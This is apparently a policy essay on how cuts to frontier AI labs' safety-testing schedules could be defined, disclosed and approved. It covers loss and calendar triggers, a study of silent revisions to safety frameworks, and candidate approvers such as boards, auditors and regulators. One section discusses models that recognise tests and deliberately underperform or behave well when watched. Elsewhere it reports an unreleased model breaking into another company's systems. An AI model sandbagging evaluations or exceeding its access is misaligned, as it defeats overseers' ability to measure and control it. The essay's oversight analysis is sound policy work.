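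A test could also be due each time pretraining loss fell by a set amount. OpenAI has made a related proposal, that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

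His comparison of OpenAI's models shows how much this omits. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137. A trigger based on loss could have made a test due for GPT-4.5 but not for the more capable o3. Such a trigger might also push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would have this effect.

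A calendar trigger avoids this weakness because a test falls due on a set date, regardless of where the gains came from. The two types of trigger work best together, with a test due as soon as either condition is met. Anthropic had such a rule until February 2026.

### When repeating a test does not help

The formula for the mean delay assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching a dangerous ability. If that chance is 50%, only about 6% of dangerous abilities escape four tests in a row. But if the testers' methods reliably find half of all dangerous abilities and can never find the other half, the first test catches 50% and the next three catch nothing new. In that case, only a better method would find the rest, however often the testers repeated the tests.

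Weak elicitation can cause repeated misses of this type. If testers never let a model reason step by step, they will probably miss the same abilities in April that they missed in January. Models that recognise tests could also cause repeated misses. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might deliberately do badly in an evaluation, and it could do so every time. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of models' behaviour and 36 tests of their abilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two types apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This does not prove that they changed their behaviour, but a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would pass four tests a year as easily as two. OpenAI expects models to become even better at recognising tests.

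Repeated misses of this kind strengthen the argument for fewer tests only if those tests are better. Running fewer tests of the same quality would leave the blind spots in place and delay the discovery of other problems.

The formula can also underestimate how much repeated testing helps. A test in July may use better tools than the one in January, and the model may be further past the threshold by then, which makes the ability easier to spot. A developer could get some idea of which problem it has from its own records. If a new technique reveals an ability that several earlier rounds missed, those misses probably had a common cause.

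### Tests that lead to no action

Testing also has little value unless someone acts on the results. The formula measures only how soon a developer learns of a danger, and the developer could learn of it in April and do nothing until October.

An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that extra inspections can achieve little by themselves. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a group of plants, bringing it up to the prescribed minimum. The plants were chosen at random rather than by the regulator. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, each of these plants was due an inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three.

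The regulator carried out the extra inspections. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that treated plants were more than twice as likely as control plants to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, and the treated plants only slightly improved their compliance.

The researchers attributed the weak result to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that its chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The costs of regulation also fell largely on extremely polluting plants, and the average extra inspection cost a plant only about half as much as a normal one. Many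 of the additional citations therefore gave plants little reason to change.

The comparison with AI is loose. Factory inspections are meant to deter companies from breaking rules, whereas safety evaluations mainly help a developer learn about its own model. The experiment also added inspections, so it did not measure the effect of removing them. Even so, it suggests that the harm from a cut depends on which tests are dropped and what would have followed from their results. Dropping a routine round on an old, unchanged model may do very little harm, but dropping one on a new model close to a threshold could do a great deal if the developer would have acted on a bad result.

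## Defining a cut and making sure the approver hears of it

An approver can refuse a change only if the change counts as a cut under its rule and the approver hears of it. A developer can test every quarter, as its schedule requires, and still do far less testing than it used to.

### Testing less at the same interval

Suppose the developer whose schedule requires biological-weapons tests every quarter must also test whenever effective compute doubles. At 81-fold growth a year, compute doubles about every two months, so the developer tests about six times a year. If it raises the trigger to a fourfold increase, which takes nearly four months, the quarterly limit comes first and the number of tests falls to four a year, even though the stated interval is still three months.

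The developer could also exempt a class of models, such as fine-tuned versions, models that only its staff use, or distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones). Meta similarly narrowed its whole framework in early 2025. The framework had covered models that "match or exceed" frontier capabilities, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Meta had deleted the words "match or". Meta published the edited file under the original version number.

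The developer could also give its testers a week instead of a month, drop an area of risk, or put less effort into elicitation, for instance by no longer training a copy of the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Weaker elicitation is especially convenient for the developer because it tends to lower the model's score, which makes the model look safer.

Finally, the developer could soften a verb in a commitment. In one of Zhu's examples, a developer promised that its safety case, the argument that its model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming" (tests in which people attack the model). It later wrote that the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary".

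Many frameworks have been noncommittal from the start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant decisions. A developer that has promised to test "as appropriate" can halve its testing without editing its framework, leaving an approver with no earlier promise to hold it to.

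### A working definition

Neither California's law nor the EU's Code of Practice defines a cut in testing, so an approval rule would need its own definition. A workable version could read:

1. Before the rule takes effect, the developer and the approver record a baseline. For each class of model and each area of risk, it states what makes a test due, which tests the developer runs, how it elicits the model's abilities and how many working days the testers get.
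2. A cut is any planned change, in a document or in practice, that would make the developer test a model later, for fewer risks, for less time or by weaker methods than the baseline requires. Making a required test optional is also a cut. An improvement elsewhere does not cancel a cut.
3. The developer may, without asking, finish one round a year up to seven days late or replace a test with a harder one. It must report these changes.
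4. If running a test would itself create a serious danger, the developer may postpone it immediately. It must tell the approver within one working day, and the postponement ends after 30 days unless the approver extends it. A test that was due before a release remains due before that release. Cost, staff shortages and launch dates do not count as dangers.

The numbers are illustrative. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, which is a starting point for setting the testers' time.

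The baseline stays fixed until the approver agrees to change it, which stops small changes from adding up. If the developer compared each change only with the previous schedule, it could lengthen a three-month interval by 10% eight times and end up testing every 6.4 months.

A frozen baseline also remains useful when a company rewrites its entire safety framework. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a full rewrite almost every sentence changes, so a reader comparing the old and new texts can easily overlook a missing trigger. Checking the new text against a short baseline is much easier.

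Freezing the baseline can keep outdated tests in use, and testers should not need permission to replace a question set that every model now passes. The exemption for harder tests is meant to allow such replacements, but the developer has to report the switch because it may call a test harder when it is merely different. Developers might also hesitate to run extra tests if they then had to keep running them, so extra tests should join the baseline only when the developer offers to add them.

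The sentence about improvements elsewhere will be the most contentious. A developer that replaces hurried quarterly tests with thorough half-yearly ones would still have to apply for approval, even though it may detect dangers sooner. The approver's job is to judge whether the new tests are good enough to make up for the longer interval. If the developer could decide that alone, it would rarely need to ask. Zhu uses the same rule when classifying changes to frameworks, counting a commitment as weakened if it becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another.

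Some ways of loosening a framework fall outside this definition. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, which affects how often it reconsiders its rules but not how often it tests. Google DeepMind made a more serious change in 2025 to a threshold that had described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", replacing the figure and the dates with "historical rates". The tests could continue exactly as before, but the company had more room to decide what their results meant. Extending the definition to thresholds would cover such changes, but the approver would then have to decide how much danger is acceptable, which is a much larger job than overseeing a test schedule.

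### Three test cases

In version 2.0 of its framework, published in July 2026, Naver replaced both its quarterly goal and its sixfold trigger with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. It announced part of this in a press release, saying that separate criteria for context, use and impact would replace a single performance criterion.

Under the working definition this is a cut, because systems already in use are no longer due for evaluation every quarter. Naver could object that the quarterly figure was only a goal. The baseline would have settled this beforehand, since the company would have had to state whether the figure was binding. The approver might still have approved the change, because a company that launches many services could test more often under the new rules.

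OpenAI's April 2025 revision is harder to classify. A footnote covers models that OpenAI derives from an existing one by fine-tuning, distillation or quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory). If the original model is below the High threshold, the derived one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI did not mention the footnote in its twelve-item changelog. Steven Adler complained that the same revision ended required tests for fine-tuned models, although Fortune (2025) quoted him as happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

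The footnote is about safety measures, so by itself it is not a cut. Stopping tests of fine-tuned models would be a cut if the baseline included them. An approver could reasonably refuse to exempt fine-tuned models but agree to exempt quantised ones, since fine-tuning can teach a model new skills and quantisation generally does not.

The approver would not have to rule on every derived model separately. It could give standing consent for models that meet the EU Code's conditions for being treated as "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

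The emergency clause would have covered Anthropic's suspension of outside cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic could have stopped the tests at once and told the approver the next day. For a pause of several weeks it might have needed an extension, and it would have had to run any missed tests before releasing the models. Without the last condition, a developer could declare an emergency and launch a model during the pause.

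### How much developers disclose about their changes

A good definition is little use if the approver never learns of the change. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that, without changelogs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them. In *Silent Revision*, completed in September 2026, Zhu tried to measure this problem.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found. From these, Zhu chose twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments through them, including those that appeared only in the later version. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly, so "we may" counts as well as "we must". A change is material if it alters one of six things:

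- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or trigger
- who acts
- how strongly the wording binds
- what the company discloses
- what follows from a result

Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to a non-binding section. The 75% includes changes that were partly stricter and partly looser, and without them it falls to 70%. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If those are counted too, the 230 make up just under half of all material changes.

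For eight of the pairs, the developer had published its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. The other four pairs came from xAI, which published none. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that a given commitment had changed and in which direction. On this strict reading, the accounts failed to convey 252 of the 392 material changes (64%). In 134 of those cases, the account did name the commitment or the kind of commitment affected. A lenient reading gives credit for that, leaving 118 changes (30%) that the accounts did not identify at all.

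An approver needs the strict reading because a partial announcement can leave out the cut itself. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement covered the new Risk Reports but not the loss of the fourfold trigger. Zhu counts this change as partly announced, so it passes under the lenient reading. But an approver who knew only about the new reports could not have refused to give up the old trigger.

OpenAI's account of its 2025 revision had a similar weakness. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a "sharper focus" on the most important risks, "stronger requirements" for reducing them and clearer guidance on how OpenAI evaluates models. But Zhu judged that 30 of the 32 material changes to OpenAI's existing commitments weakened them.

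The table gives the results for the three kinds of commitment that matter most to a testing schedule.

| Subject of the commitment | Material changes with a published account | Not identified, strict reading | Not identified, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities and risks the developer tests | 28 | 46% | 25% |
| When tests are due and what counts as crossing a threshold | 60 | 60% | 18% |
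| How the developer tests | 58 | 72% | 41% |
| All commitments in the study | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The groups are small, and Zhu draws no conclusions from the differences between them. Still, changes to testing methods had the highest rates of the three groups on both readings, and these are the changes that can make tests shallower without altering the schedule.

Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings in their accounts. The gap nearly disappears on the lenient reading, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention the area affected about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but to describe the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be most interested in what they have added.

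### How reliable the figures are

A Claude model made the first pass at classifying the changes, using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of the rest. Three further runs of the model differed from at least one of Zhu's classifications on 249 entries, and Zhu re-examined all of those. No other person classified the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude, and two of the twelve pairs came from Anthropic's own framework.

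The re-examination lowered the lenient headline figure from 53% to 30%, but the strict one only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models then classified a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and how, but less closely on whether the developer had announced it. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions, so the 30% is a rough estimate.

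The results also depend on how finely one divides a document. When changes are counted by section instead of by commitment, developers' own summaries failed to identify 49% of them on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one. Even on this most generous count, an approver who relied on the summaries would have missed one change in five.

### A list of every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked, would satisfy this requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for its largest revision, which it made in February 2026. Zhu traced one of the five in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's two written summaries left two of them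 unclear or unmentioned.

A redline can also make important changes hard to find. The one Zhu traced contained 15 edits, six of them editorial, and for two of the five material changes it didn't show whether the commitment had become stricter or looser. Zhu acknowledges that a developer could formally comply with the duty by marking every change without explaining any of them.

An approver would also need the list earlier, with the request for sign-off, whereas Zhu's list would accompany a revision that the company has already made. The rule could give the developer a reason to list every cut by limiting consent to the cuts on the list. If the developer left one out, the baseline would still apply, and testing less would be a breach.

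The approver should also keep its own copy of the baseline. Anthropic publishes a changelog for a separate compliance document, but it has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders can read its description of the changes but can't check it. Zhu's collection includes nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Most were harmless corrections, but in one, Meta narrowed its framework.

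### Duties to report changes in Europe and California

Under the EU Code, a company that updates its framework must include a changelog explaining how and why. It must give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of the update being "confirmed". Samwald and colleagues define a confirmed update as one that has received the approvals that the applicable governance procedures require. In practice these are the company's own procedures, so the five days begin after the company has decided.

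In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a longer deadline. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper notes that the law does not define a material modification, so the developer initially decides whether a change has to be justified.

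In Europe, the developer that decided in mid-March to skip its 1 April tests would give the AI Office its new framework about a week later, before the tests were due. In California, the public might not see the framework until mid-April. The AI Office would have time to object, but the new schedule would already be in force and would stay in force unless the Commission used its enforcement powers. Neither set of rules makes the change wait for anyone outside the company, so both provide for notification rather than sign-off.

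These laws also require less detail than an approver would need. A company can describe how and why it changed its framework, or justify the change, without naming each commitment it weakened. Zhu found no sign that California's law had made developers more forthcoming. On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

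Under the EU Code, a company may submit its report on a new model up to 15 business days late, but only if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. These conditions apply to the report, not to the tests, and the company can release the model in the meantime.

The Code could also accommodate sign-off without any change to its text. Companies must describe in their frameworks how they decide that an update is confirmed. No signatory has to require outside approval, but if one wrote into its procedures that an outside approver must agree to any cut, an update containing a cut would not be confirmed until the approver agreed.

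### California's clause on internal use

California gives developers even more freedom over when they submit summaries of risks from internal use, because the Office of Emergency Services cannot reject the schedule a developer chooses. The law does require the schedule to be "reasonable", and the state Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under the law, might argue in court that a very long interval is not.

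The public probably wouldn't notice a longer interval, because the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft described by the California State Assembly would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law has no such requirement.

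### Reductions that never reach a document

The duties to report a revised framework don't apply when a company gives its testers less time without changing the framework's text. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework, but only if the framework made a promise specific enough to break. The EU Code requires signatories to assess, normally once a year, whether they have followed their frameworks, and to explain any lapses. A company could shorten several rounds of testing before that assessment was due.

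An approver could find out about cuts sooner by requiring a short record after each evaluation round, listing the dates, tests, elicitation methods and number of working days the testers had. Comparing this record with the baseline would reveal a reduction even if the developer did not consider it one. The extra work should be modest, since signatories of the EU Code already have to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and show them to the AI Office on request.

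False records would still be a danger, and testers are the people best placed to expose them. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the Attorney General a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. The late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it may not cover an outside tester who reports getting five days of testing instead of the promised twenty. An approval rule could require developers to let outside testers report their actual testing time directly to the approver.

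## Who could approve or refuse a cut

A body that could approve or refuse cuts would need to understand the tests, see the developer's records and have power that the developer could not ignore. It would also need to decide in reasonable time, although a delay does little harm to safety if the old schedule stays in force until the decision. The bodies that come closest to having such power are inside the companies. The outsiders who know the tests best can only publish what they find. The European Commission has legal power, but it acts only after a change has been made.

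### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Suppose Anthropic's managers wanted to publish Risk Reports once a year instead of every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of the company's framework, which took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the framework would propose the change. The board would decide whether to approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could object but not block the change. Anthropic would have to publish the new text no later than the day it took effect.

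The Trust does have binding power over some other decisions. Normally the chief executive and the officer approve each Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Trust. Both bodies must explicitly approve it, however, if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic might concede, for example, that its model could help someone build a weapon, but argue that a rival's model already on sale would help just as much. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

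The Trust can therefore reject a report for relying on comparisons with competitors, but it cannot reject a change that would halve the number of reports. Anthropic could close this gap by adding one sentence to its framework that requires the Trust's approval for any change that reduces testing. The board could later delete that sentence after only consulting the Trust, as it could with the Trust's existing powers over Risk Reports, unless the new rule also required the Trust's approval for its own repeal.

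The Trust also has indirect influence over the board because it can appoint a majority of the directors, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Directors it appointed may take its objections seriously, and it could eventually replace directors who approved a bad cut. But replacing directors would be a drastic response to a disagreement about one testing interval, and it would come too late to stop a developer that decides in mid-March to skip tests due on 1 April.

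The Trust chooses its own new members. When it appointed Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of the company's management and investors and said they hold no equity in it. Other members include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. They have broad experience, but few people outside AI safety testing can judge whether a thorough half-yearly test would catch more than a quick quarterly one. The Trust would need technical advisers, and could use the outside reviewers it already approves.

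Access to information is less of a problem. Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly on model training, evaluations and safeguards, and the Trust receives each Risk Report along with staff criticism of it. But the company gives the briefings, so it may leave out a reduction that managers consider unimportant.

Neither the board nor the Trust has a vote on reductions that leave the framework's text unchanged. Version 3.4 sets no dates for evaluations, so managers could run fewer of them between Risk Reports without proposing a change to the text. Anthropic has promised to report notable changes to its safeguards, usually in the next Risk Report, but has not promised to report changes in how often it tests. Staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports, but running fewer tests is not a breach if no rule required them.

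Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for California's law, and the board-and-Trust procedure in version 3.4 applies only to changes to the main framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised the compliance framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal use, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If the Trust gained a right of consent over the main framework alone, Anthropic could still loosen the compliance framework, which is the one California enforces, without the Trust's agreement.

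### OpenAI's advisers and directors

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power than Anthropic's board, because the group can recommend against a change to the Preparedness Framework but OpenAI's leadership can adopt it anyway. The group's members work with the evaluations, so they can judge a test plan well, and they can respond within days. However, they would be refusing a request from their own employers.

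The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's leadership. Under the April 2025 framework, the committee can see how the company's safety processes work, demand reports and review decisions. The framework also lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

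The power to reverse a decision is weaker than the power to withhold consent, even if the same directors hold both. If OpenAI's managers lengthened the interval between tests in March and the committee first discussed the change in May, the tests due in April would already have been missed. The directors could order the company to run those tests late, but only if someone told them about the change.

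OpenAI could easily close this gap by adding a rule that no cut takes effect until the committee approves it, because the committee already exists and has the right to information. It could add this rule, or change the committee's existing role, in the rewrite it announced in August 2026.

### Auditors and board committees under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

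1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find

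The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

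The auditors check whether a company's controls operate as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer promises quarterly tests, runs them on time and passes its audit. It then changes the schedule to twice a year, runs those tests on time and passes again. An auditor could criticise the new interval as too long, but the accord does not require it to, and the change would take effect even if the auditor objected.

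The board committee would be in a stronger position. If an auditor reported the longer interval as a problem, the committee would be responsible for making sure the company dealt with it. But, as National Law Review points out, the accord does not specify how the committee should work or how it must respond to a serious finding. The accord also sets no qualifications or standards of independence for auditors. It does not require anyone to publish their reports, so the public might never learn that an auditor had objected to a cut.

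The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. But it commits six large companies to setting up most of what sign-off would require. A company could include its evaluation schedule in the minimum standards due in January and forbid managers to loosen it without the committee's consent. An auditor could then check both the tests and the consent. The decision would still rest with the company's own directors, and a later board could withdraw the rule.

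### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Auditors usually arrive after a cut has been made. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies also accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. They could hear about a planned cut while managers were still discussing it.

METR sent the first such team to Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their assessments without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

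These terms are better than those most outside evaluators get. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without permission, but they see less. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. If Anthropic halved the time it gave a bottom-tier evaluator, the evaluator might need the company's permission to tell the public.

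Even METR may not see everything. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic and OpenAI for promising employee-like access but argued that neither was fully providing it, because both have intellectual property to protect. This may matter less for approving cuts than for assessing a model's overall risk. An approver needs test plans, dates, results and staffing records, but not most of a company's training secrets.

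Embedded evaluators have no power to refuse anything. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that they can observe the decisions that govern how it builds its models and verify that it keeps its commitments, but that it remains responsible for the models' safety. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but those inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR is a nonprofit that can only criticise.

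Anthropic could agree by contract not to make cuts without METR's consent. METR has the expertise and could respond quickly. But a team of six would have to divide its time between studying the models and deciding on requests, and it would later have to assess a testing programme that it had itself approved. METR might be more useful reporting to a separate approver, especially because it is well placed to notice undocumented reductions.

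There are still few such evaluators. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build more capacity. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled what information embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Anyone writing a sign-off rule that depended on these evaluators would have to settle those questions first.

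### Proposals to put a regulator behind the evaluators

Several US proposals would connect outside evaluators to someone with legal power. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review AI companies and their most advanced models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026), an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model's distribution. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

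This procedure suits an emergency but would be almost useless against a cut in testing. Moving from quarterly to half-yearly tests does not by itself endanger anyone's life, so it could not meet the threshold. The cut could also make the threshold harder to meet later, because a company that tests less produces less evidence of danger.

Calvin objected that the draft would require the judge to weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm to the public from leaving a dangerous model available, and that it would override state laws such as California's. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to rewrite the section on state laws and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the figure of 50 deaths. He defended the judge's role as a check on abuse, but agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used the power.

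The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, would also have licensed outsiders verify companies' safety practices. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's draft a variation on that bill, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Neither bill is law, so neither gives an evaluator any power over testing schedules today.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went further than either the accord or Anthropic's draft. He called for compulsory outside testing of models above a certain level of training compute, and for a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. He acknowledged an old objection to such regulation, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated decisions well. Authorised private testers could supply some of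 that information, though a developer might look for the most lenient one.

His November essay added that companies should have to assess a new frontier model each time they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This would limit cuts without needing an approver, because a developer can drop a trigger from its own framework but not one that the law imposes. The legislature would in effect have refused in advance any cut below the legal minimum.

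Under a legal minimum of this kind, a company could still reduce any testing it does beyond the minimum. The events Amodei lists could also be far apart, so a developer that used the same model internally for eight months might not have to do a new assessment in that time, even if better tools had made the model more dangerous. An approver could decide on cuts to testing above the minimum, while the law required the rest.

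Amodei also proposed that a much more capable model should not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend this period. This would give an outside body direct control over a developer's timetable. But if the agency did nothing, the waiting period would end and the developer could go ahead, whereas sign-off would require the agency's approval.

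Mowshowitz supports compulsory testing and audits but doubts that they will constrain companies much. He asks who would decide what a risk report must contain and whether it was good enough, and he expects that a company could satisfy the letter of such a rule without serving its purpose if it wanted to. An approver of cuts would face a narrower version of this problem, because it would only have to judge whether a proposed schedule was worse than a recorded baseline. That judgment is harder to game than a judgment about whether a model is safe.

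### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models against developers that sell in the EU. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

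None of these powers requires a developer to get permission before it tests less often. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks, but it does not set how often they must run evaluations. To challenge a cut, the Commission would have to show that the new schedule no longer met these general duties. A company that had signed the Code of Practice could answer that it had explained its reasons in a changelog, as the Code requires.

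The developer also has an advantage in timing. In the March example, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, would have about a week before the April tests and would probably need much longer to gather evidence and order a remedy. A fine would punish the company without showing what the missed tests would have found. The Commission could order a late evaluation, which would at least limit the delay.

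The power may still influence decisions beforehand. A company that expects the AI Office to object might discuss a cut with it informally, or decide not to make one. A formal right of consent would go further, because the developer would have to justify the cut first and the Commission would not have to build a case against it. The Commission would also need many more specialist staff, since it would have to rule on every request instead of choosing its cases.

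### Government testing institutes

In the United States and Britain, government testers know a good deal about dangerous abilities but have little control over developers. Trump signed an order in June 2026 to create a framework for government reviews of advanced models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each called it an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. The reviews are voluntary. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would be published, according to Semafor. Companies that had not attended the government's briefing could therefore have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not seen.

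Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. If a company gave either government less time with a model, or stopped providing models, the testers could object but could not force the company to reverse its decision.

These bodies would have two advantages as approvers. They test models from several companies, so they can tell whether one developer's reasons for cutting a test are plausible. For instance, if three companies still found a biology test useful, a fourth would have trouble arguing that it had become worthless. Government testers may also have classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators lack.

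To use these advantages, the testers would need legislation or a binding agreement that gave them the power to refuse a cut. Developers now share models partly because the testers can't use the results against them, and they might share less with a body that could reject their requests. A law could require developers to share models, but it would be harder to compel the informal help that testers also rely on.

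Any government approver would also need protection from political pressure. Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to block models to four kinds of risk and add safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Power over testing schedules is less open to abuse, since the most an official could do to a company is make it continue tests it has already promised. But an official could still refuse one company's request and grant a rival's for political reasons.

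### A standards body, or a rival

AI companies could also create their own body. Those that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Anthropic's framework goes further and recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic suggests that, until governments set up such a system, standards organisations or auditors could review the arguments and enforce high standards by voluntary agreement.

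A standards body could address the competitive pressure to cut testing, which an approver inside a single company cannot. If every developer had to test at least quarterly, none could gain a lead by testing less often than that. The body would be slow because its members would have to agree, so it would be better at setting a common minimum than at ruling on one company's request in two weeks. Its members might also agree on a minimum so low that none of them had to change anything. Under a voluntary agreement, a company that disliked a refusal could leave.

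Competing developers could also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models and published the results. Few outsiders could match a rival's expertise, and a rival may still run a test that the developer has dropped.

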